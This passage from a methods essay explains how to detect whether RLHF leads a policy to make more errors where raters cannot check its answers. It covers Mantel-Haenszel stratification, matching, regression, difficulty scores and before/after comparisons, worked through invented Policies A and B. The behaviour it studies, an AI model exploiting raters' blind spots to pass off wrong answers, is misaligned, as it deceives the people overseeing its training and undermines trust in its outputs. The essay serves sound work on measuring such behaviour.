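The researcher should finish the first two steps before looking at which items the policy got wrong, since otherwise they may be tempted to try several groupings and keep the one with the most striking result. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, argues for this order in all non-experimental studies and describes a US government study that followed it. The study examined whether limited surgery for early breast cancer was as safe in ordinary practice as in six randomised trials, where the differences in five-year survival ranged from −1.3 to +1.5 percentage points. The team removed the survival data from about 5,000 patient records, sorted the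 patients into five groups by their estimated chance of receiving each operation, and checked that patients within a group were similar in other respects. They compared survival only after finishing these steps. The differences within the five groups ranged from −3.6 to +1.4 points, with no overall advantage for either operation, much as in the trials. Stratification can therefore give results close to those of an experiment, at least when the records contain whatever influenced the choice of treatment.

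### Policy B and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Policy A, the invented policy that never misleads its raters, errs equally often on checkable and uncheckable items of the same difficulty. Policy B, also invented, attempts the same 1,000 items and makes as many errors as Policy A at each difficulty level, 50 on easy items and 250 on hard ones, but more of its errors are on items that raters cannot check.

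| Items | Policy | Uncheckable items wrong | Checkable items wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Easy | B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 3.08 |
| Hard | A | 175 of 350 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Hard | B | 210 of 350 (60%) | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 4.13 |
| All | A | 185 of 450 (41.1%) | 115 of 550 (20.9%) | 2.64 |
| All | B | 230 of 450 (51.1%) | 70 of 550 (12.7%) | 7.17 |

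An ordinary accuracy benchmark would not distinguish the two policies, even if it reported easy and hard items separately.

To combine the groups, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel proposed a formula in 1959 that is still standard. For each group, let *n* be the number of items, W_u and R_u the numbers of uncheckable items that the policy got wrong and right, and W_c and R_c the same for checkable items. Then

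OR_MH = Σ (W_u × R_c / n) ÷ Σ (R_u × W_c / n),

where Σ means adding up over the groups. With a single group, this is the ordinary odds ratio.

For Policy A, the easy group contributes 10 × 360 / 500 = 7.2 to the numerator and 90 × 40 / 500 = 7.2 to the denominator. The hard group contributes 175 × 75 / 500 = 26.25 to each. The ratio is 33.45 / 33.45 = 1.0. For Policy B, the numerator is 20 × 370 / 500 + 210 × 110 / 500 = 14.8 + 46.2 = 61, and the denominator is 80 × 30 / 500 + 140 × 40 / 500 = 4.8 + 11.2 = 16. The ratio is 61 / 16 = 3.81.

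Among items of similar difficulty, Policy B's odds of error are nearly four times as high where raters cannot check. The pooled ratio of 7.17 doesn't show this, because an honest policy can have a pooled ratio that high too. With the same items and raters, a policy that gets 3% of easy items and 94% of hard items wrong, whether or not raters can check them, has a pooled odds ratio of 7.3 and a Mantel-Haenszel ratio of 1.0.

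In terms of errors, Policy B makes 230 on uncheckable items, when we would expect 185 from difficulty alone. The 45 extra errors are 4.5% of the items, which equals the average within-level covariance of 0.045 in the earlier decomposition. The other term is 0.05, as for Policy A. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, a significance test that goes with the formula, squares the 45 and divides it by the variance expected by chance. The usual threshold is 3.84, and the result is about 60 for Policy B and zero for Policy A.

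The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own odds ratios, and Policy B's hard group has 70% of the weight. It is a fair summary when the groups' odds ratios are roughly similar, as 3.08 and 4.13 are. But if the odds ratio were 4 among easy items and 0.25 among hard ones, the average could be near 1 and hide the opposite associations, so a study should also report each group's odds ratio.

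Differences in error rates are easier to interpret than odds, but they require a choice of which items to average over. The doctor in *Confounding Factors* can apply his group averages to an imaginary population that is half overweight. The same method, applied to a test that is half easy and half hard, gives Policy B an error rate of 40% on uncheckable items and 17.1% on checkable ones, a gap of 22.9 points instead of the pooled 38.4. Averaging over the mix found among the uncheckable items, most of which are hard, gives a gap of 28.7 points. Both figures are correct, so a study needs to state which one it reports.

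### How many groups are enough

Two difficulty groups remove the confound completely for Policies A and B, because their items have only two levels of difficulty. The difficulty of real items varies continuously. Within a group that runs from fairly hard to extremely hard, the uncheckable items will tend to be harder, so some of the confound remains.

In 1968, the statistician William Cochran worked out how much bias remains after stratifying on one continuous confounder, using the example of age in a study of smoking and lung cancer. The review *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) reports his result as five groups removing at least 90% of the bias. In *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1981) state more cautiously that this holds for many continuous distributions.

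A simplified case shows where the number comes from. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve, the error rate rises linearly with difficulty, and uncheckable items are slightly harder on average than checkable ones but have the same spread of difficulty. Within any difficulty group, the two kinds of item differ in average difficulty in proportion to the variance left inside that group. The percentage of bias removed by equal-sized groups is therefore the percentage of the variance in difficulty that lies between groups, which is 64% with two groups, 79% with three, 86% with four, 90% with five and 96% with ten.

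The rule assumes that difficulty is the only confounder and that the score measures it accurately. If the error rate jumps, for example where problems become too long for the policy to finish, a group that straddles the jump can keep much more than 10% of the bias. The rule applies to differences in averages or rates, as *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* specifies, and doesn't automatically carry over to odds ratios.

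Collecting more items does not reduce the bias that remains after stratification. Suppose an honest policy has a pooled gap of 20 points, all of it due to difficulty, and stratifying into five groups leaves a tenth of that, or 2 points. In a test of 100,000 items with Policy A's overall rates, 2 points would be about seven standard errors, so the honest policy would appear to have a small but highly significant excess of uncheckable errors.

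Larger tests should therefore use more groups. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* describes 5 to 10 groups as conventional and 10 to 20 as feasible with large samples, but warns that estimates become unstable when groups are too small. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* finds conflicting advice in the literature, including a recommendation to repeat the analysis with different numbers of groups, which seems the most useful check here. If the gap keeps shrinking as the groups get finer, it is probably due to remaining differences in difficulty, but if it settles at a stable value, coarse grouping is not the cause.

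### Pairing items, and fitting a curve

Matching is stratification with the smallest possible groups, each containing one uncheckable item and one checkable item of equal difficulty. The Mantel-Haenszel formula still works. A pair in which the policy got both items right, or both wrong, adds nothing to the numerator or denominator. A pair with only the uncheckable item wrong adds ½ to the numerator, and a pair with only the checkable item wrong adds ½ to the denominator. The odds ratio is therefore the number of pairs with only the uncheckable item wrong divided by the number with only the checkable item wrong.

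Policy B's items can form 250 such pairs, 100 of them easy and 150 hard. If we pair the items at random within each group, we should expect about 85 pairs in which only the uncheckable item is wrong and 22 in which only the checkable one is. The ratio is 3.8, as before. For Policy A, both counts would be about 47.

Pairing leaves 200 hard, uncheckable items without a partner because there are only 150 hard, checkable ones. If the researcher drops the unpaired items, the result describes an easier set of items than the original. Using each hard, checkable item several times keeps all the uncheckable items but makes the result depend heavily on a few partners. When difficulty is continuous, exact partners are rare, so the researcher has to limit how much the difficulty of paired items can differ. This limit is called a caliper, and a tighter one gives closer but fewer pairs.

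After matching, it is worth checking that the two sets of items are equally difficult. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* advises against using a significance test for this, since the test can miss a difference just because matching discarded so much data. Comparing the sets' average difficulty in units of standard deviation avoids this problem.

Regression replaces the groups with a curve. A typical model is

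log odds of error = α + β × U + γ × D,

where U is 1 for uncheckable items and 0 for checkable ones, and D is the difficulty score. The quantity exp(β) is the odds ratio for uncheckable items at a fixed difficulty. For Policy B it comes to about 3.76, slightly different from 3.81 because the two methods weight the groups differently.

Regression uses every item and needs no cut-off points, but it can extrapolate to difficulty levels where there are no checkable items to compare. Suppose an honest policy errs on 5% of items at difficulty 1, 10% at difficulty 2 and 50% at difficulty 3, and that all items at the first two levels are checkable but none at difficulty 3 are. A straight line through the checkable items predicts 15% errors at difficulty 3. The regression would attribute the other 35 points to uncheckability, even though uncheckability has no effect on this policy's errors.

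Even when the groups overlap well, regression can give biased results if the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Rosenbaum and Rubin report that for certain steeply curved relationships, regression on one confounder can increase the bias by up to 304%, or overcorrect it by 298%, when the confounder has twice the variance in one group that it has in the other. A common rule of thumb is to trust regression only if the groups' averages differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Policy A's checkable and uncheckable items differ in difficulty by 1.2 standard deviations. This doesn't bias the result when there are only two difficulty levels, because a straight line can fit two points exactly, but regression alone would be a poor choice for a real test set with the same imbalance. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* recommends grouping or matching first, then using regression to remove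 the small differences that remain.

### Choosing items that separate difficulty from checkability

All these methods require some items that are easy but uncheckable or hard but checkable. If every hard item were uncheckable and every easy one checkable, no analysis could separate the effect of difficulty from that of checkability. In the test set for Policies A and B, the 100 easy, uncheckable items and the 150 hard, checkable ones make the comparison possible.

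A crossed design includes such items on purpose. The examples below assume a rater who has a calculator, a few minutes and no internet access.

| | Raters can check | Raters cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the policy | Add two four-digit numbers | Translate a simple sentence into Finnish, for a rater who reads no Finnish |
| Hard for the policy | Find the two prime factors of a large number | Prove an olympiad theorem |

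Problems whose answers include the evidence needed to check them are the natural source of hard, checkable items. Besides factorisation, *Variation in Verification* mentions dual certificates, which prove that the solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. Suppose the task is to make x + y as large as possible while 2x + y is at most 8 and x + 2y is at most 7, and a policy answers x = 3 and y = 2, for a total of 5. To confirm that nothing does better, a rater can add the two limits, which gives 3x + 3y ≤ 15, so x + y ≤ 5. With hundreds of variables, finding the best solution takes far more work, but checking it still only requires multiplying and adding the limits. Long anagrams are a simpler example.

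Easy but uncheckable items arise when the policy and the raters know or have read different things. A policy with a 400-page report in its input may easily answer whether the report mentions a particular supplier, but a rater with a paper copy and five minutes cannot confirm that the supplier is never mentioned. Whether an item belongs in this cell depends on the raters, so the researcher has to test them on it.

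With equal numbers of items in all four cells, difficulty is unrelated to checkability, so even pooled error rates can be compared fairly. If Policies A and B had 250 items in each cell and kept the same error rate within each cell, Policy A would err on 30% of both checkable and uncheckable items. Policy B would err on 17.1% of checkable items and 40% of uncheckable ones, the same 22.9-point gap that averaging over a half-easy, half-hard test gave earlier.

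Odds ratios can change under stratification even when there is no confounding. In the balanced test, for example, Policy B's pooled odds ratio is 3.24 and its Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 3.75. This is called noncollapsibility, meaning that the odds ratio for a mixed population need not equal the average of the odds ratios within its groups. The fall from 7.17 to 3.81 in the original test therefore does not measure exactly how much difficulty contributed. To measure that, a researcher can compare differences in rates, or average the rates across groups before computing the odds ratio.

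The examples in the table are also weak because translation and factorisation differ in much more than difficulty and checkability, and a policy might just be bad at factorising. A better design creates both kinds of item within one type of task by changing what the raters have. During training, raters could receive worked solutions for geometry problems but not for algebra problems of the same difficulty, and a second training run could swap the topics. If errors gather in whichever topic lacks solutions, the topic itself cannot be the reason. Which problems come with solutions has to depend on something the policy can detect, such as the topic, because if raters received solutions for a random half of all problems, the policy could not tell on a new problem whether its mistakes were likely to be caught.

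### When a group has only one kind of item

Often, the hardest items are all uncheckable. W_c and R_c are then both zero for that group, so it adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel-Haenszel formula. The final ratio therefore leaves out the hardest items, with no error message or other sign that it doesn't cover the whole test.

If all of Policy B's hard items were uncheckable, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would be 3.08, which is the ratio for easy items alone. It would describe only 50 of the policy's 300 errors and provide no evidence about the hard items, where raters would probably most want to know whether the policy is misleading them.

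Rubin describes a study of whether visits from sales representatives made doctors prescribe more of a weight-loss drug. The researchers sorted 250,000 doctors into 15 groups by how likely they were to receive a visit. In two of the groups every doctor had received one, and in four no doctor had. No amount of such data could show what the doctors in those six groups would have prescribed in the opposite case, and Rubin regards any estimate for them as resting on assumptions the data cannot test.

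A difficulty group with very few items of one kind is nearly as bad as a group with none. If only four of 500 hard items were checkable, and the policy got about half of them wrong, the error rate on those four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 496 uncheckable items would not help much, because the smaller set limits the comparison's precision. The researcher can look for more hard, checkable items, or restrict the conclusion to the range of difficulty that contains both kinds. The restriction is easiest to understand as a simple rule, such as "items that at least 20% of the comparison models solve".

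### Comparing the gap before and after training

To find out whether RLHF added to a gap, a researcher can run the same procedure on the pre-RLHF model, using the same items, groups and labels for what raters can check.

If the starting model has no gap, every scale leads to the same conclusion about whether training introduced one, because equal error rates show no gap on any scale. Suppose Policy A is the starting model and Policy B is the result of training it with RLHF. On hard items, the gap goes from 0 to 33 points, the ratio of the error rates from 1 to 2.25, and the odds ratio from 1 to 4.13.

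But the starting model may well have a gap, and training usually changes the overall error rate too. In this invented example, both are true of a group of equally hard items:

| | Uncheckable items wrong | Checkable items wrong | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| After RLHF | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 2.00 | 2.43 |

The gap in error rates has shrunk as a difference but grown as a ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers. The policy was 1.5 times as accurate on checkable items as on uncheckable ones before training and 1.21 times as accurate afterwards, so the ratio of accuracies has shrunk. The odds ratio avoids this dependence, since swapping errors and correct answers only inverts it.

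Errors fell from 40% to 15% on checkable items and from 60% to 30% on uncheckable ones. How to interpret this depends on what honest training would have done. If honest training removes the same proportion of errors everywhere, the uncheckable rate should have fallen to 22.5%, and the actual 30% might suggest that the policy learned to keep errors that raters miss. If it removes the same number of percentage points everywhere, the uncheckable rate should have been 35%, and the policy did better than expected. If it reduces the odds of error by the same factor everywhere, the expected rate is 28.4%, close to the actual 30%. Statistics alone cannot settle which of these assumptions is right.

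A control copy rewarded for correct answers avoids dependence on the choice of scale, because it shows how much a policy improves on each kind of item when raters have no influence. If the copy ends with error rates of 15% on checkable items and 22% on uncheckable ones, the RLHF policy's 30% on uncheckable items is an excess on any scale. The comparison works best when the two policies are about equally accurate on checkable items, because the choice of scale then makes little difference. Without such a copy, a study should at least report all four error rates so that readers can try other scales.

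A change in a gap is also harder to detect than the gap itself, because it combines sampling error from four error rates instead of two. With 350 uncheckable and 150 checkable hard items, and error rates like those of Policies A and B, the margin of error for the change would be about ±13 points if the two policies' answers were independent.

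## How should difficulty be measured?

Stratification, matching and regression all rely on a difficulty score for each item, and they remove the confound only as far as that score is accurate. The score should estimate how likely the policy would be to get the item wrong if raters had never influenced its training. Among items where this likelihood is the same, an honest policy would err equally often on checkable and uncheckable items, however good or bad the raters were. Difficulty for people matters only as far as it helps predict this likelihood, even when the raters are people.

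Nobody can observe that likelihood, because the policy under study did train on ratings. Researchers have to use a substitute from people, the text of the item or other models.

### Scores from people and from the item's text

Zhou and colleagues' scale of expected human failure rests mostly on features that a program can compute. They tried several candidates for each type of task and kept the one that best matched survey respondents' expectations. For the practical tasks, the chosen measure combined the word counts of the input and output with the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. They advise caution about small differences on the scale.

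The score predicts models' errors, but it records people's expectations, not their performance. Many science questions score close to 100, so a group of items at the top of the scale may mix questions a policy routinely solves with questions it never solves.

Measuring difficulty by people's actual success rates avoids the gap between expectation and performance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students, with difficulty scores based on the students' results. Few datasets have comparable scores, and the scores reflect what was hard for the students, which may be very different from what is hard for a language model.

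Solving time is another option, but it depends on a task's length as well as its difficulty. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes a person several minutes but requires no insight. Times also exist only for people who finish, so if slow solvers give up on the hardest items, those items look quicker to solve than they are.

A researcher can also measure difficulty without a survey by using a feature such as the number of carries. This takes almost no effort, and training cannot change the score. However, a feature works only within one type of task, and sometimes fails to track difficulty even within that type. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared simple features with the difficulty of items for language models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems,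 but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder problems.

### Scores from other models

The average pass rates in *Variation in Verification* come from 960 attempts per problem, 64 by each of 15 models. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with up to 22 points for five attempts by one model. Scoring all 4,444 problems this way takes over four million answers, each of which must be graded against a known correct answer. The main findings held up when the researchers also tried an estimate that doesn't need known correct answers.

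An average pass rate can hide differences between models. A score of 50% might mean that every model solves the item half the time, or that half the models always solve it and the others never do. In the second case, the score is a poor guide to how any particular policy will perform. Using a panel of models similar to the policy in strength and reasoning budget reduces this problem.

Pass rates are also hard to compare if different models attempted different items. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

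P(model *j* answers item *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_j − β_i))),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit below, 27%. Only the difference between the two numbers matters, so the scale has no natural zero.

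Suppose that only strong models, with an ability of 2, attempted item X, and only weak models, with an ability of 0, attempted item Y. Both items have a pass rate of 60%. The Rasch model gives X a difficulty of about 1.6 and Y about −0.4, so a model of ability 1 should solve X 36% of the time and Y 80% of the time. But if every model attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their pass rates and changes only the spacing between them.

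Kordi and colleagues fitted this model to public leaderboard results covering between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six datasets. They then sorted each dataset into ten difficulty groups and tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not contributed to the difficulty scores. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. Difficulty estimated from one set of models can therefore carry over to newer ones, which is necessary when studying a new policy.

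The Rasch model assumes that a single number describes each model's ability, so a model that is more likely than another to solve one item should be more likely to solve all of them. Real models have particular strengths. If a policy is unusually weak at geometry, neither a Rasch score nor a pass rate will show that geometry items are harder for it than for the panel.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to have the policy rate the difficulty of each item. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested such ratings with 38 language models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each model rated every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, in a separate conversation from the one in which it answered. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185, so the ratings account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

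| Models' own rating | Share answered correctly | Never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (rated easiest) | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (rated hardest) | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models' ratings identified the hardest problems but hardly distinguished among the rest. A researcher who grouped items by these ratings would put problems the model never solves in the same "easy" group as problems it always solves. The study is a preprint with only 60 problems, and pooling 38 models may understate how well each one ranks the problems, because models can use the rating scale differently. Even so, the flat accuracy across the two easiest groups is a good reason not to use a model's rating as the only control.

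### Where human and model difficulty disagree

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. They compared their Rasch scores with school grade, expert ratings, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, but the correlation with answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions.

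This is strong evidence against using such measures as a stand-in for model difficulty, but weaker evidence about human difficulty. Answer length is a property of the text, not a human judgement, and none of these measures records how many people fail. Grades and expert ratings also have only a few levels, which limits how closely they can match a fine-grained scale. The result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because their items ranged from three-letter anagrams to sums of 100-digit numbers, and almost any sensible measure can separate such extremes.

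Two studies of what language models represent internally give a more direct comparison. In the earlier one, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, simple models that predict a label from a network's internal activations. They tested 60 language models before the models had written any answer. The best probe for difficulty based on human results had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true scores, compared with 0.58 for difficulty based on other models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that language models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. However, the human scores were for AMC contest problems and the model scores were for GSM8K, so the different questions could explain the gap.

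The later study removes this objection by using the same AMC problems for human difficulty and model success rate. Probe predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Part of this gap is probably noise, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated the success rate of one model, gpt-oss-20B, from five attempts per problem. But the gap was also large for smaller models with 50 attempts per problem. A simple model given only the words of the question, without activations, reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of what the probes picked up may be surface features of the text.

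A difficulty signal can be easy to read without being the right one to control for. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on gpt-oss-20B's own results predicted which problems it would fail better than human difficulty scores did, at every reasoning setting. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's prediction of model difficulty also fell as the model reasoned more, from about 0.65 at the lowest setting to about 0.45 at the highest. This evidence comes from one fairly small model on mathematics problems, but if it holds more widely, human scores will become worse controls as policies reason for longer. A model panel therefore seems better as the main score, with human results as a second measure where they exist.

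### Keeping the score independent of what is being tested

An accurate difficulty score can still bias the comparison if it depends on the training under study, the policy's own failures, or the raters.

The researcher should fix the difficulty score before the training under study and never update it from the trained policy. Akimitsu took this precaution in a different experiment, which added an irrelevant passage to each of the same problems. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet models rated the altered problems as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale (p = 0.07). Controlling for a rating that the passage had changed would have removed part of the passage's effect from the estimate, so Akimitsu used only ratings of the original problems. Training can also change a policy's internal signals. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small mathematics model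 with rewards for correct answers, probes for model-based difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers.

Even without any such change, the difficulty score cannot come from the tested policy's own failures. Policy B's error rates are 7.5% on easy checkable items, 20% on easy uncheckable ones, 26.7% on hard checkable ones and 60% on hard uncheckable ones. Suppose a researcher measures these rates precisely over many attempts by Policy B and sorts the items into three groups, with cut-offs at 15% and 40%. The middle group then contains the 100 easy uncheckable items, with 20 errors, and the 150 hard checkable items, with 40 errors. Its odds ratio is (20 × 110) / (80 × 40) = 0.69. The other two groups each contain only one kind of item and add nothing to the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, so Policy B appears to err less where raters cannot check.

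This is a selection effect. Policy B's extra errors on uncheckable items made those items look harder than they are, so the researcher compared them with checkable items that really are harder. If the researcher instead sorts items by whether the single answer under study is correct, every "hard" item is wrong and every "easy" item is right, so no comparison is possible. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own performance face a similar problem, and they often equalise performance between conditions or control for it statistically. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that this can introduce bias as easily as remove it.

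It is therefore best to leave the tested policy out of the panel. In a panel of 15 it has a fifteenth of the weight, so an excess of 30 percentage points on some items would move their score by only 2 points, but leaving it out has no drawback. Other panel members can cause the same problem if they were trained on similar ratings and learned the same habits. Researchers can check for this by including models without such training in the panel.

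The score should not come from the raters either. Raters who cannot check an answer may well label the item hard even when it is easy to solve. If they label half of the 100 easy uncheckable items as hard and everything else correctly, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio falls from 1 to 0.84 for Policy A, which is honest, and from 3.81 to 3.31 for Policy B. Both policies look better than they are because the mislabeled easy items lower the error rate among uncheckable items labeled hard. Expected failure rates could be biased in the same way if the survey respondents resemble the raters.

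The score also has to measure only how hard an item is to solve, not how hard its answer is to check. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97, and finding the largest city within 98 km of Altea scores 93. A rater can check the answer "acknowledgements" by crossing off 16 letters, but can check the city only by knowing the region or looking it up. The two items are about equally hard to solve but differ greatly in how hard they are to check, which is the kind of pair a matched comparison needs. If the score included the effort of checking, the two items would get different scores and the researcher could not match them.

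### What a noisy score leaves behind

Random errors in the score cause a different problem, because they leave part of the confound in place. Suppose a researcher has the right two difficulty levels for Policy A but mislabels a random 20% of the items, calling 100 easy items hard and 100 hard items easy. These are the expected results:

| Labelled group | Uncheckable items wrong | Checkable items wrong |
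|---|---|---|
| "Easy" (500) | 43 of 150 (28.7%) | 47 of 350 (13.4%) |
| "Hard" (500) | 142 of 300 (47.3%) | 68 of 200 (34.0%) |

Both groups now show a gap of more than 13 percentage points, although Policy A's true gap is zero. In the "easy" group, 70 of the 150 uncheckable items are really hard, compared with only 30 of the 350 checkable ones. The comparison is therefore still largely between hard items and easy ones, as the pooled comparison was.

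The Mantel-Haenszel adjustment lowers the ratio from a pooled value of 2.64 to 2.01, still far from the true value of 1. The accompanying test statistic is about 23, far above the significance threshold, and would be about 230 with ten times as many items.

Stratifying by difficulty removes much less confounding when even a modest share of the labels is wrong. With two equally common difficulty levels and a share *m* of labels wrong at random, stratification removes (1 − 2*m*)² of the covariance that difficulty produces, which is 81% for *m* = 0.05 but only 36% for *m* = 0.2. Mislabelling on this scale can easily happen. If a researcher gives a comparison model with Policy A's error rates three attempts at each item and labels an item hard when any attempt fails, 27% of the easy items and 12.5% of the hard ones get the wrong label. With 64 attempts and a sensible cut-off, fewer than one item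 in a thousand would be mislabelled, and the remaining errors would come from differences between the comparison model and the policy.

Controlling for an imperfect measure of a confounder can leave some of the confounding in place, which epidemiologists call residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how misleading this can be with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions, the false association persisted after controlling for heat ratings 92% of the time.

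They gave the ratings a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of the variation came from the real temperature and the rest was noise. They consider this typical of a single question in a psychological survey. The mislabelled difficulty scores have a reliability of 0.36 by the same definition, so the two examples are about equally noisy.

When a study is large, measuring difficulty more reliably can still leave a high false positive rate. In one of their calculations, with 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, the rate was 76% at a reliability of 0.4 and 25% at a reliability of 0.8, compared with 5% for a valid test. As with coarse difficulty groups, larger samples make false positives more likely, so the risk is especially high for researchers who test policies on tens of thousands of automatically graded items.

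Readers learn very little from a study's claim to have "controlled for difficulty" unless it also reports how difficulty was scored and how reliable the score was. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes the same problem across non-experimental research, where authors may write that they controlled for a variable when they did not.

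### Correcting for the noise

Combining several measures is the simplest remedy. If three independent labels are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, and Policy A's adjusted ratio falls from 2.01 to 1.58. With continuous scores, averaging six measures that each have a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.8. Both calculations hold only if the measures' errors are independent. Two panels drawn from the same model families probably share many errors, while a panel score and a human success rate probably share fewer.

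Repeated measurement also shows how noisy a score is. Two independent sets of labels that are each wrong 20% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A researcher who sees 68% agreement can work backwards to an error rate of 20%, and then use it to correct the results. Of Policy A's 450 uncheckable items, 150 carry the label "easy". If *x* of the 450 are really easy, then

0.8*x* + 0.2(450 − *x*) = 150,

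so *x* = 100. The same equation for errors, of which 43 out of 185 are in the "easy" group, gives 10 errors on these 100 items. Repeating the step for the checkable items gives 40 errors on 400. The error rate is 10% for both, as it should be, and the corrected odds ratio is 1.

Latent-variable models extend this idea to continuous scores. They treat each measure as the unobserved true difficulty plus noise, and estimate the noise and the effect of checkability together. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, a common method of this kind, whenever a study has several measures of the confounder.

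If there is only one measure, its reliability has to be an assumption. The researcher can then repeat the correction over a range of assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. For both invented policies, with 20% of labels really wrong, the corrected Mantel-Haenszel ratios are:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 5.93 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 5.25 |
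| 20% (correct) | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 25% | impossible | 2.41 |

Correcting for 25% mislabelling would give Policy A a negative number of errors on easy uncheckable items, so its data rule out a rate that high. Policy A's excess disappears at a lower, plausible rate. Policy B's ratio stays above 2 even at 25%, which is close to the highest rate its data allow, so random mislabelling cannot account for its excess.

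Westfall and Yarkoni apply this procedure to two personality questionnaires that each measure agreeableness. Each questionnaire appeared to improve predictions of drug use beyond the other, but that conclusion holds only if both have a reliability of at least 0.92. Their measured reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so each one's apparent contribution probably came from noise in the other.

The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to checkability and to the policy's mistakes. If raters call uncheckable items hard, their errors already push the ratio too low, and the correction would lower it further. The correction also needs more data. Westfall and Yarkoni estimate that detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2, when the confounder is strong, takes about 200 observations with a perfect measure of the confounder, 400 with a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 with a reliability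 of 0.4. So for a fixed budget, extra attempts per item to improve the difficulty score may help more than extra items.

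## What does comparing answers to the same question before and after training show?

Every method so far needs a difficulty score, and noise in the score leaves part of the confound in place. A researcher who has the policies from both before and after RLHF can do without a score by giving them the same items. Each item's topic, wording, length and difficulty are then the same for both answers, so none of these can explain why raters treat the answers differently. Wen and colleagues rely on this item-level control in their study.

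Comparing answers to the same question before and after training shows whether training made raters more likely to accept a wrong answer to that question, whereas a stratified comparison shows whether a policy's errors concentrate where raters cannot check.

### How the item cancels out

A simple model of how raters treat wrong answers is

logit P(accept | wrong) = item effect + rater effect + *b* × trained.

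The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. "Trained" is 1 for an answer from the policy after RLHF and 0 for an answer from the policy before it. The item effect measures how readily raters accept wrong answers to that item, whichever policy wrote them. It includes difficulty and every other fixed property of the item, measured or not. The rater effect measures how lenient a rater is. Training multiplies the odds that a rater accepts a wrong answer by exp(*b*), so *b* is zero if RLHF has not made errors harder to catch.

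Suppose for now that all raters are equally lenient. For one item, let p₀ be the chance that a rater accepts the wrong answer from before training, and p₁ the chance for the wrong answer from after it. The chance that raters accept only the later answer is p₁(1 − p₀), and the chance that they accept only the earlier one is p₀(1 − p₁). Dividing the first by the second gives

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = exp(*b*).

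The odds that raters accept a wrong answer before and after training both contain the item effect as the same factor, so it cancels in their ratio, exp(*b*). If exp(*b*) is 2.5, for example, the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises from 80% to 91% on one item and from 10% to 22% on another. These items differ greatly in how hard they are to check, but on both of them raters are 2.5 times as likely to accept only the later answer as to accept only the earlier one.

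The estimate of *b* therefore comes entirely from discordant pairs, in which raters accepted one of the two answers and rejected the other. If raters accepted both answers, the item may just be hard to check, and a large enough item effect would explain the result whatever *b* is. The same applies in reverse if they rejected both. In this invented example, both policies got the same 100 items wrong:

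| | Accepted after RLHF | Rejected after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted before RLHF | 30 | 15 |
| Rejected before RLHF | 35 | 20 |

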